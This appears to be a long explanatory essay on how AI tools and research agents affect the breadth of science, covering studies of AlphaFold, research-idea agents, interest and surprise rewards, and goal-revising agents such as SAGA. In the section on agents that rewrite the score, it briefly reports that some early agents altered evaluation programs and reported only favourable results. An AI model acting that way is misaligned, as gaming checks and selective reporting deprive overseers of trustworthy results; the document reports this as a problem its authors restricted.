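Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. So even if AI narrows science, scientists have little personal reason to avoid it, much as Kitcher's chemists had little reason to leave the crowded method.

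Hao and colleagues still found these advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the advantages. The claim about narrowing needs even more caution. They found that the availability of data seemed to determine where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to AI use. If AI methods work only where data are plentiful, AI papers will cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, even if nobody gave up a data-poor topic to write them. Adding such papers to a field doesn't remove any topic from it, so to show that AI has narrowed science as a whole, researchers would have to show that scientists moved away from other work.

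A shared method could also make papers look alike. Two abstracts that mention neural networks have some vocabulary in common, which may bring them closer together in the embedding even if one is about earthquakes and the other about tumours. Papers that use electron microscopes might span a smaller area of the embedding than average for the same reason. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another method would show how much of the 4.63 per cent is due to AI.

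The study is also mainly about conventional machine learning. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few numbers, were among the methods scientists used most. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the period since ChatGPT appeared, but they call that analysis preliminary. Their method also misses anyone who used a language model without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

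Another large survey supports the finding that AI papers cluster, but not the claim that AI caused the clustering. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227 million works in 46 fields. A language model extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract, then classified the methods as AI or not. The AI-based works covered fewer topics and cited computer science more often. In most fields, journals also retracted them more often. Castro-Torres and colleagues warn that scholars may start choosing topics because those topics let them use AI.

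Individual AI papers can still be unusually original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million publications and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on measures combining novelty and citations. This is compatible with narrowing, because if 100 biologists each apply the same type of neural network to cell images, each paper may combine ideas that biologists had rarely put together before, yet the 100 papers will resemble one another. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at recombining existing knowledge, while papers that adapted AI to a problem were more likely to introduce new terms. These findings are correlations, which may arise because scientists with original ideas are more willing to try new tools.

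### Research agents compared with people

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked each agent for a new research idea. Five agent designs, each running on five language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields. One design answered a single prompt. The others revised their ideas, debated them or held tournaments between them, and could search for more papers. All the prompts included a request for novelty, and one required ideas "unlike anything seen before".

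Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average cosine distance between all pairs of ideas in the same research area. Cosine distance is 0 when the embeddings of two texts point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Because this measure averages every pair, it depends less on outliers than knowledge extent does.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
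| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite them |
| Share of next year's frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite them |

The gap in breadth appeared with every design and every model. Different designs working in the same area had an average distance of 0.572 between their ideas, so mixing designs closed less than half of the gap. This is consistent with other tests, in which models from different companies gave similar answers. Mathematics was the only field in which the agents' ideas were not narrower than the human papers, but the difference of 0.008 was too small to distinguish from chance. Even there, the agents stayed closer to the starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

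Four of the five models were open-weight, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and were well behind the best models of late 2026. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was too expensive to run on more than a sample of starting papers from 2022. It produced the narrowest ideas, with a breadth of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. A more capable model therefore didn't solve the problem, though one model and one year of papers can't establish a trend.

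Using five starting papers is a more serious difficulty. An idea that draws on several papers tends to fall between them, and midpoints are less spread out than the papers. Suppose one set has papers at 0 and 10 on a line and another has papers at 2 and 12. The four papers are 7.3 apart on average, but ideas halfway between the papers in each set, at 5 and 7, are only 2 apart. Proposals that people wrote from the same five abstracts might show some of this narrowing too, and would be a fairer comparison than the starting papers.

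The instructions probably affected the distances as well. Under one prompt, the agent had to propose an idea "grounded in the literature above", and under another it had to keep a particular paper as its focal point. The human authors had no such instructions, and a scientist may cite a paper for its method while studying something different. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from their starting papers (a distance of 0.382), but they also had the lowest breadth of the five designs. Its prompt called for machine learning models and datasets in every field, including sociology and chemistry, which may have moved its ideas away from the starting papers and closer to one another.

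The third measure rewards an agent for anticipating what will be popular. Tang and Yang identified the most common tenth of keywords in each field's papers from the following year, then counted how many appeared in the agents' ideas. By this standard, Alexander du Toit's work on continental drift in the 1930s would have looked like poor exploration, because few geologists took up the subject soon afterwards. The results also suggest that the measure doesn't track exploration. Of the five designs, the single-prompt design stayed closest to its starting papers but covered the most keywords. The smallest model also covered more keywords than any other model.

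Tang and Yang also had language models compare each of the agents' ideas with the five papers it started from. About 90 per cent of the ideas used a method that was not in those papers, but only 10.5 per cent addressed a new research question, so the agents mostly looked for new ways to answer existing questions. The 10.5 per cent figure is approximate, because three models that checked the labels all agreed on 74 per cent of the judgments about questions. There is also no comparable figure for human papers, many of which address existing questions too.

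### What AlphaFold did to biology

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses something close to a natural experiment. In July 2021, DeepMind began releasing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, and within about a year they covered nearly every known protein. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures scientists had already worked out in the laboratory, but they provided the first structures for the rest. If structures matter to other research, work on the proteins that had lacked them should have grown faster after 2021.

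Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, only about 8 per cent of which had a laboratory structure before AlphaFold. They counted the papers that expert curators had linked to each protein, excluding papers that reported structures, and compared the growth in papers on proteins that already had a structure (solved) with the growth for those that did not (unsolved). For example, if papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 a year and papers on unsolved ones from 500 to 660, the first group would have grown by a factor of 1.10 and the second by 1.32. Research on unsolved proteins would therefore have risen by 20 per cent relative to research on solved ones.

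The actual relative increase averaged 16 to 25 per cent after AlphaFold's release, depending on the method of counting papers linked to several proteins, and reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Attributing this increase to AlphaFold assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is plausible because they did so before 2021. Papers on previously unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the tool caused the increase rather than some other change at the time.

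One example is the protein Tmem81. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's team knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's predictions suggested that Tmem81, which nobody had known played a role in reproduction, formed a complex with two other sperm proteins that attached to Bouncer. The team confirmed this with experiments. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* explains that scientists were interested in many proteins whose structures were unknown, but some had been impractical to study with laboratory methods.

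The increase is relative, so it measures a shift in attention, not the total amount of research. It would also be 20 per cent if papers on solved proteins had fallen from 1,000 to 900 while papers on unsolved ones rose from 500 to 540. Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so attention remained very uneven even after the increase. Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early tests of potential drugs, although that estimate is imprecise. They suggest that biologists may first need to learn what the newly visible proteins do.

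*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For proteins it could predict in full with confidence, AlphaFold raised the number of new laboratory structures by 41 per cent, but the growth came from proteins that scientists had already solved and often solved again in a different shape or attached to another molecule. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with novel folds fell by 62 per cent. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), by contrast, found a strong association between the use of AlphaFold 2 and novel protein structures, so the evidence on novel structures is mixed.

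Mohnen and Gans's results don't contradict Hill and Stein's main finding, because one study counted structures and the other counted papers about everything else. A biologist who can download a predicted structure can study an obscure protein without waiting for a crystallographer, and the crystallographer then has less reason to work on that protein. If researchers determine fewer novel folds today, future structure-prediction programs could have less varied training data. Additional shapes and combinations are also valuable in themselves.

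### Why all three results can hold

A tool that analyses existing data can draw scientists toward well-documented subjects, while one that supplies missing data can draw them toward poorly documented ones. Suppose every project needs $50,000 of analysis, and a project on a poorly documented subject needs another $100,000 to collect data. One tool cuts the cost of analysis to $10,000, and another cuts the cost of collecting data to $10,000.

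| Tool | Well-documented subject | Poorly documented subject | How many times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $150,000 | 3 |
| Cheaper analysis | $10,000 | $110,000 | 11 |
| Cheaper data | $50,000 | $60,000 | 1.2 |

An AI tool that analyzes existing data makes both well-documented and poorly documented subjects easier to study, but it makes the well-documented ones much more attractive by comparison. That would produce the clustering that Hao and colleagues found, though research on poorly documented subjects could still grow in absolute terms. A tool that supplies new data nearly removes the disadvantage of neglected subjects, as AlphaFold did for many proteins. AlphaFold can be both types of tool at different stages, since its training depended on plentiful data, but biologists who used its predictions no longer needed a laboratory structure for each protein.

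The agents that Tang and Yang tested ran no experiments and collected no new measurements, so they could only rearrange what people had already written. An agent with access to a laboratory might do better, but it would still have to choose questions worth testing.

The effect may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between known results. When the AI is weak or moderately good, it makes work in familiar areas easier, and scientists do more of it. They attempt more novel research only when the AI is capable enough. If this is right, later systems could reverse any narrowing that studies of older methods find. But the models are theoretical, and nobody knows how capable the AI would need to be.

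Hill and Stein provide the best causal evidence, but only for one tool and one area of science. Hao and colleagues cover far more of science, but their comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the reasons scientists had for using it. Tang and Yang controlled what each agent read and which model it used, but they studied proposals, and nobody knows which of the human or AI ideas would have worked.

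### Separating the target from the tool

None of the three studies isolates the effect of a checkable target. The AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied include projects that tried to raise a benchmark score and projects that used AI for other purposes. Tang and Yang's agents had no fixed evaluator that could confirm success, although in some designs a language model ranked the ideas. The agents' ideas were still narrow, so narrowing can happen without a checkable target. AlphaFold's developers had such a target in the CASP contest, but the biologists who used the predictions were pursuing their own questions. The developers' fixed target helped the biologists widen their research, which a study of the developers alone would have missed.

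A better comparison would vary the target and the use of agents separately. Researchers could recruit 120 teams in a field where a program can score some results, such as the design of battery materials, and give them all the same literature, data and budget. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get research agents. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would have to raise a score. The other teams would have to learn something important about the same subject, and a panel would judge their findings at the end.

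Suppose the breadth of the projects turned out as follows:

| | No score to raise | Score to raise | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| With agents | 0.56 | 0.48 | −0.08 |

In these invented results, agents and a score each narrow research on their own. The score narrows it by an additional 0.05 in teams with agents, and this difference is the added effect of delegating to agents with a checkable target. The researchers would need to measure breadth between teams as well as within them, because 30 teams could each concentrate on one idea and together cover 30. People who didn't know which teams had agents should also judge how many projects addressed a new question, since an embedding may not distinguish a new question from a new method.

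Because narrowing can be justified, the researchers would also have to follow the teams for years and compare their discoveries. The benefits of HHMI's long appointments took years to appear, so a one-year trial could easily favour the teams given a score to raise.

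## Rewards for interest, surprise and changing goals

People can work without a score because they can judge what to try next. A research agent that makes thousands of such choices needs a rule, because no panel could rate each one in time. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for interesting tasks or surprising results, and some have let agents rewrite their own objectives.

### Open-endedness depends on the observer

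An open-ended search should keep producing new and worthwhile results, but that description doesn't define "new" or "worthwhile". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace both words with statements about prediction. Suppose a system turns out a sequence of products, such as designs or papers. An observer who has seen the first t products predicts a later one, number T. The average error of that prediction is E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

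Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition means that if the observer stops learning at any point, each product is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict. The definition excludes both common forms of the noisy-TV problem. Static never becomes harder to predict, and when channels change at random, the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

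But some noise still meets both conditions. Suppose a walker tosses a coin at every step and moves one metre left or right. An observer's best prediction of a later position is the last position they saw, and the average squared error equals the number of steps in between.

| Positions seen so far | Error for step 4 | Error for step 5 | Error for step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
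| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row and fall down each column, so the walker is open-ended by this definition, although an observer learns only its position. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a sensible observer wouldn't care about the walker's position. In their definition, the observer decides what is interesting by choosing how to measure the error. A research student, for example, ignores a paper's font and studies its method. The definition is exact once the observer has chosen a measure, but it gives no guidance on which measure to choose.

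Observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended. In one example from Hughes and colleagues, a machine keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might not find them new, but an engineering student may find them new and learnable. AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who improved by studying them. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in its strategies. Anyone who asks for open-ended research therefore has to specify whose predictions count, and Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers.

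A system can stop being open-ended. By one estimate, AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, stopped showing new abilities after about a month of training. The definition of open-endedness also doesn't require a system to explore everything. For example, researchers beat Go programs modelled on AlphaGo's successor with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

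### A language model as the judge of interest

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2023) use a language model to judge what is interesting. They argue that every formula for interest has produced strange results when agents maximized it, whereas people can recognize an interesting task without defining one. A model trained on human writing may have acquired some of this ability.

OMNI trains an agent on many tasks, favouring those on which the agent's success rate is changing, a form of learning progress. That rule can still leave the agent practising endless variations of one skill, so OMNI also prompts a language model with a description of what the agent can do to predict which other tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If ten tasks show equal progress and nine are boring, the interesting one gets about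 99 per cent of the practice instead of 10 per cent.

The main test used Crafter, a simple game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain amount of wood. They also added 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The other tests used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks.

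| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter tasks learned | Interesting Crafter tasks learned | BabyAI tasks learned | Kitchen tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

These figures are medians over ten runs. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time, or more than 60 per cent in the kitchen. With OMNI, the Crafter agent hardly practised the boring tasks, yet it learned about 68 of them, compared with about 46 when trained on learning progress alone. Practising varied skills evidently helped with the repetitive ones too. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 generated OMNI's tasks, while the other methods drew theirs at random and often got tasks that were too hard. The gap may be due as much to the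 feasibility of GPT-4's tasks as to how interesting they were.

The Crafter test also used easy cases. Zhang and colleagues decided that collecting several pieces of wood was boring, and GPT-3's judgements matched theirs so closely that using their own labels instead made almost no difference. The model also did well when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them. These results show that a language model can recognise repetition, but not that it can recognise a promising idea that most experts dismiss.

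A judge of this kind almost certainly inherits the tastes in its training data, because the method depends on them. Those tastes help it avoid pointless repetition, but relying on them is riskier in research. A model trained on the geology papers of the 1930s would have learned mostly that continents can't move, and might have rated du Toit's work a waste of time. The AI model that chose pictures on a version of Picbreeder also produced a less varied collection than people had. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which surveyed scientists about AI-generated hypotheses, calls today's models "largely optimised to predict, not to wonder". It also argues that experts not only rate ideas but together develop the criteria for judging them. A model that has learned past criteria would be slow to adjust when they ought to change.

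Researchers could test for inherited taste by training a model only on papers published before a certain date and having it rate later ones. They could then check its ratings of work that experts ignored at the time but later found important. They would also have to include ignored work that never proved important, or a model that rated every odd idea highly would do well.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to *OMNI*, still uses a language model to decide whether a new task is interesting, but first compares the task with the most similar ones in its archive. This helps it catch repeats the model would otherwise miss, much as researchers check the literature before publishing.

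Zhang and colleagues also expect Goodhart's law to apply if developers train a system to produce tasks that the judge rates highly. The system would eventually find tasks that score well without being interesting. They suggest updating the judge with human ratings as often as necessary. In their experiments, they didn't train the model that proposed tasks to score well with a judge, so they didn't test how soon this problem would appear.

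### Surprise as a change of belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) reward surprise in *AutoDiscovery* because they think interest is too subjective to guide a search. The user gives the system a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it on the data and analyses the result. Before and after the test, it prompts a language model many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, and estimates the model's belief from the answers. The difference between the two beliefs is the Bayesian surprise.

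They measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula as information gain in curiosity rewards. If the probability that the hypothesis is true moves from p to q, the divergence is:

D = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

Surprise is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a test raises the model's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the surprise is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. If it raises the belief from 0.9 to 0.95, the surprise is about 0.02 nats, because the belief was already high.

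AutoDiscovery calculates changes in belief more cautiously. It treats each belief as a probability distribution and pools the model's answers from before and after the test. If the model gave 30 answers each time, evenly split before the test and unanimous after it, the average would move only from 0.5 to 0.74.

The original search also used an all-or-nothing reward instead of the size of the surprise. It gave one point if the average belief crossed 0.5, or started or ended exactly there, and zero otherwise. The table compares this rule with the divergence and with the simple change in belief, using single probabilities.

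| Belief before | Belief after | Divergence (nats) | Original reward | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show a flaw in the rule, which gives no reward for a large change in belief that stays on one side of 0.5 but a full point for a trivial change that crosses it. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the rule with a reward that grows with the change in average belief.

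The system organises its hypotheses as a tree, and each new hypothesis builds on the results along its branch. It favours branches that have produced many surprises but gives a bonus to those it has rarely visited. Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. The system found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets.

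The researchers also checked whether the findings surprised people. Three raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject assessed each hypothesis. When the search rewarded Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the model's belief changed, 67 per cent of the findings surprised the raters, compared with 11 per cent when it rewarded the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising. However, raters typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, and a minute each is enough for a first reaction but not for a specialist's considered judgement.

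The raters' scores for interest are also relevant to OMNI. Average ratings for interest were between 0.73 and 0.76 out of 1, whether the search had rewarded surprise, interest or usefulness. Ratings for usefulness were just as close together. In this test, rewarding hypotheses that a language model rated as interesting didn't produce hypotheses that people found more interesting. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of the concept, but people may also rate most hypotheses as interesting when they see them one at a time.

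### Surprises that are mistakes or repeats

A surprising result may be wrong. Suppose a model rates 105 hypotheses as unlikely, and 100 of them are false. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of supporting a false hypothesis, about five of the 100 will seem true. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true hypothesis, about four of the other five will be confirmed. About five of the nine surprises are then flukes. This share will grow as the model's ratings become more accurate, because fewer real surprises will be left. A laboratory could screen out most flukes by repeating each surprising test on new data, but a search confined to one dataset can't do that unless it sets some data aside at the start.

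Other surprises repeat what the search has already found. If a test shows that richer people in a dataset save more, the hypothesis that poorer people save less should no longer surprise anyone. The original AutoDiscovery would reward it again because it always asked for the model's initial belief without mentioning earlier results. For *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts in neuroscience and social science whether earlier findings would have helped them anticipate such surprises. The experts thought so for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

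The researchers then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its belief. The number of surprises fell by a net 37 per cent. About 54 per cent of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16 per cent of the original number appeared, because earlier results sometimes misled the model.

Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. With the corrected reward, the system tested different hypotheses but found almost the same number of real surprises, meaning those that remained after the model had seen the earlier results. The search improved only when Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the system picked hypotheses. The new version discards duplicates and any hypothesis for which earlier results have substantially changed the model's belief. From the rest, it chooses the one least like anything it has tested. This version found 31 per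 cent more real surprises than the original, or about 41 more in 500 experiments. Discarding duplicates accounted for about half of the gain.

So even a search for surprise needed something like novelty search to make it explore more widely. The researchers warn that their filter may also discard hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears. They used a language model's beliefs both to guide the search and to measure its success, so the 31 per cent gain doesn't show that people would learn more from the new results.

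### Agents that rewrite the score

Scientists often revise a scoring method after seeing which candidates it favors. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that automates this process with two loops. The inner loop searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, language-model agents examine the best-scoring candidates, identify what is wrong with them, propose new objectives and write programs to score them. The inner loop then searches again using the new objectives. Scientists can take part in the outer loop or leave it to the agents.

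In one task, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. It started with objectives for killing bacteria and avoiding toxicity, and its molecules had to differ in structure from existing drugs. A version with fixed objectives raised predicted activity so much that its molecules became less like usable drugs. The full system detected this pattern without human help. It also found that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly, so it added scores for stability in the body and for resemblance to known drugs.

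Du and colleagues made SAGA's 28 best molecules and tested them in the laboratory. Four stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four had little effect on human cells at the dose needed to stop the bacteria. It was unlike any known antibiotic and is a reasonable starting point for a drug project, but it needs to become more potent and better at getting into bacteria. The laboratory tests didn't include molecules from the fixed-objective version, so the evidence that changing the objectives helped comes from computer predictions.

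SAGA also designed small antibody fragments to attach to PD-L1, a protein that matters in cancer treatment, and three of them did. SAGA developed a combined score that separated these three from the fragments that didn't attach (p = 0.03), which none of the standard scores did alone. This is modest evidence that an agent can improve a proxy.

In both tasks, scientists still chose the overall goal. For the antibiotics, they also chose the five final measures of success, including resemblance to known drugs. SAGA therefore produced a criterion the experts already held, which is useful but different from discovering a goal nobody had thought of.

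### A vote among objectives

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, combine many objectives instead of replacing one with the next. Their agents wrote programs to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause in a long list holds. A solver that is fast on small puzzles may perform very badly on large ones, and testing it on large ones takes a lot of computing time. Any score that is quick to compute is therefore a guess about how a solver will perform on puzzles it hasn't tried.

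The agents produced 414 solvers and 42 objectives, and each objective ranked all the solvers. The system compared every pair of rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. It then gave each objective a weight:

weight = max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

An objective's weight falls with its age, which is the number of rounds between its appearance and that of the newest objectives. The final ranking is the weighted average of all the rankings. An agent that reviews the objectives can also raise or lower their weights.

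The vote showed that at least one score was misleading. An objective supplied by an expert ranked one solver second because its times on small puzzles followed an almost perfect curve, although nobody had tested it on puzzles with more than 320 variables. The combined ranking put it 172nd. The top solver in that ranking needed about 655,000 steps to solve a typical puzzle with 2,560 variables. A carefully tuned standard solver had solved fewer than half of these puzzles after 25 million steps, so the new one was at least 38 times faster.

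However, the vote was not clearly better than a good fixed objective. Zhang and colleagues ran further searches and compared them by reach, which is the largest puzzle size at which a solver finished more than half of 100 puzzles within its budget. Each search started from a solver with a reach of 453 variables.

| Objective used in the search | New solvers tried | Final reach |
|---|---|---|
| Combined vote | 166 | 1,280 |
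| Combined vote without the reviewing agent | 166 | 905 |
| The expert's fixed objective, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| The expert's fixed objective, second run | 166 | 640 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 62 | 453 |

The expert's fixed objective gave both the best result and a much worse one, and it produced the project's fastest solver. The original search with the vote had reached 1,810 variables. Voting may be more reliable than a single objective, but one or two runs per method are too few to tell. The fixed objective in the last row was a poor one because the starting solver could already solve most puzzles with 320 variables, so the score left little room to reward improvement on larger ones.

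### The regress of objectives

Zhang and colleagues argue that writing a second score to measure how good the first one is "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level." In their project, a second-level score might reward objectives that correctly predict performance on large puzzles. But somebody would still have to decide which large puzzles matter, and the agents could learn to write objectives that predict performance only on those puzzles. A third-level score to prevent this would need the same kind of decision.

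The vote is meant to avoid the regress by not relying on any single objective, but it treats agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose three objectives rank the solvers A, B, C and a fourth ranks them C, B, A. The fourth has a τ of −1 with each of the others and gets no weight, even if it is the only correct one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the vote can't distinguish a well-informed majority from an echo chamber. Their safeguard is the reviewing agent, but it runs on the same language model as the agent that writes the objectives. If the errors of all 42 objectives had a correlation of 0.5, averaging them would be about as reliable as averaging two independent ones.

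An agent that can change its objective may also make its task easier. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, some of Zhang and colleagues' agents drifted from their goals, altered the evaluation programs or reported only favourable results. The final system therefore fixes each agent's role and limits what it can change. Zhang and colleagues also chose reach themselves as the measure for comparing the searches. As with SAGA, the agents could revise the scores that guided their work, but people controlled the standard for judging the results.

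*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objective fixed and uses a language model to widen the range of candidates. A statistical model, updated after every experiment, predicts which candidates are worth testing. After 200 evaluations on an antibody design task, the system's average binding score was 18 per cent better than that of a language model alone. A footnote to the paper's definition of discovery excludes problems whose objective, search space or method of evaluation nobody can yet specify.

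## Whether exploratory research can be specified

Exploratory researchers work on many of the problems that definition excludes. People who say such research can't be specified may mean that whoever commissions it can't do one of four things: describe the result, state the question, set a procedure, or give a standard for judging what the work produces. A checkable target both describes the result and supplies the standard, because the result wanted is whatever the evaluator accepts. Exploratory work has no description of the result, but it may still have a question, a procedure and a standard, each of which can be rough and can change as the work goes on.

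### Problems whose goals form during the work

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for a solution, which a machine could apply. The solver can represent every state from start to goal, every possible move, and any knowledge that might turn out to be relevant. If the problem involves the physical world, the solver knows exactly how each action will change it. Finally, all of this takes a practical amount of computing.

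A proof checker provides the test, but Simon doubts that even theorem proving has all six features. A mathematician may find a proof by analogy with something outside the stated problem, as Alpöge did with his toy problem. People can therefore specify a result exactly while leaving the method almost completely open.

Designing a house is further from the ideal. The client gives the architect a budget and a number of rooms, far too little to test a design against. Other requirements come up during the work. Only on reaching the heating system, for example, does the architect recall that it must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Simon calls such a problem "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". He adds that an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms, so a procedure can shape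 a result that nobody has described.

Simon concludes that ill-structured problems don't require a new kind of problem solving. A program could alternate between solving the current subproblem and retrieving new requirements, which is roughly how SAGA revised its objectives for antibiotics. This account is most convincing when the missing requirements already exist in someone's memory or in a handbook, as SAGA's did. But in some research, nobody yet has the concepts needed to state them.

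### An experiment without words for its result

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, calls work in this situation "exploratory experimentation" and argues that it still follows systematic guidelines. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four main features in Steinle's description. Experimenters vary the conditions systematically and look for "if this, then that" rules. They often have to revise their concepts to state those rules, and they try to reduce the experiment to the conditions the effect requires.

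One example is the French chemist Charles Du Fay's work on static electricity, which he described in December 1733 in *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*. Part of it was an ordinary test of a hypothesis. The English experimenter Stephen Gray had written that how strongly a body attracts depends on its colour. Du Fay hung up nine silk ribbons, and an electrified glass tube attracted the black one first and the red one last. But the differences disappeared when he warmed or wetted the ribbons, and colours cast by a prism on white gauze had no effect. He concluded that the dyes, not the colours, had caused the differences.

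Du Fay also wanted to know when electrified bodies attract and when they repel. Researchers at the time thought of electricity as a single property, and some doubted that electrical repulsion existed. Du Fay varied the bodies' material, size and distance, and the way he electrified them. He soon found that an electrified body attracts a body that isn't electrified, then repels it once it has become electrified too. This let him keep a piece of gold leaf floating above an electrified glass tube. He then brought other electrified bodies near the leaf. Glass repelled it, as he expected, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it, which baffled him.

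Through further trials, Du Fay sorted his materials into two classes. He called the electricity of glass, wool and hair "vitreous", and that of amber, copal and silk "resinous". Bodies with the same electricity repel each other, and bodies with different electricities attract. He could then classify any new material by electrifying it and bringing it near an electrified silk thread. The material is vitreous if it attracts the thread and resinous if it repels it. A program could apply that test, but nobody could have written the program before Du Fay had the two classes.

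| What Du Fay could have written down in advance | Test of colour | Study of attraction and repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One of two known answers, yes or no | Nothing, because nobody had the idea of two electricities |
| Question | Does colour affect attraction? | When do electrified bodies attract, and when do they repel? |
| Procedure | Change the colour without changing the dye | Vary the material, size, distance and other conditions |
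| Standard | Whether the difference remains | A short rule that covers every case |

Du Fay came across the odd behaviour of copal partly by chance, but also because he was deliberately trying different bodies near the leaf. He wrote that "chance" had thrown the principle in his way.

The standard in the last row could even have been a score. Suppose Du Fay had 20 electrified bodies, 10 vitreous and 10 resinous, and scored each rule by how many of the 190 pairs it predicted correctly. A rule that electrified bodies always repel would be right for the 90 pairs of the same class, or 47 per cent, and the rule of two electricities would be right for all 190. A list of all 190 outcomes would also get a perfect score, so the score would have to include predictions for new bodies. The list doesn't cover those, but with the two-electricities rule, a single trial against the silk thread is enough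 to predict how a new body will behave with all 20 others. People can therefore state a standard before anyone has the concept that will meet it, but somebody still has to decide what is worth predicting. His letter also describes sparks flying from his own body, and a score based on attraction would have left them out.

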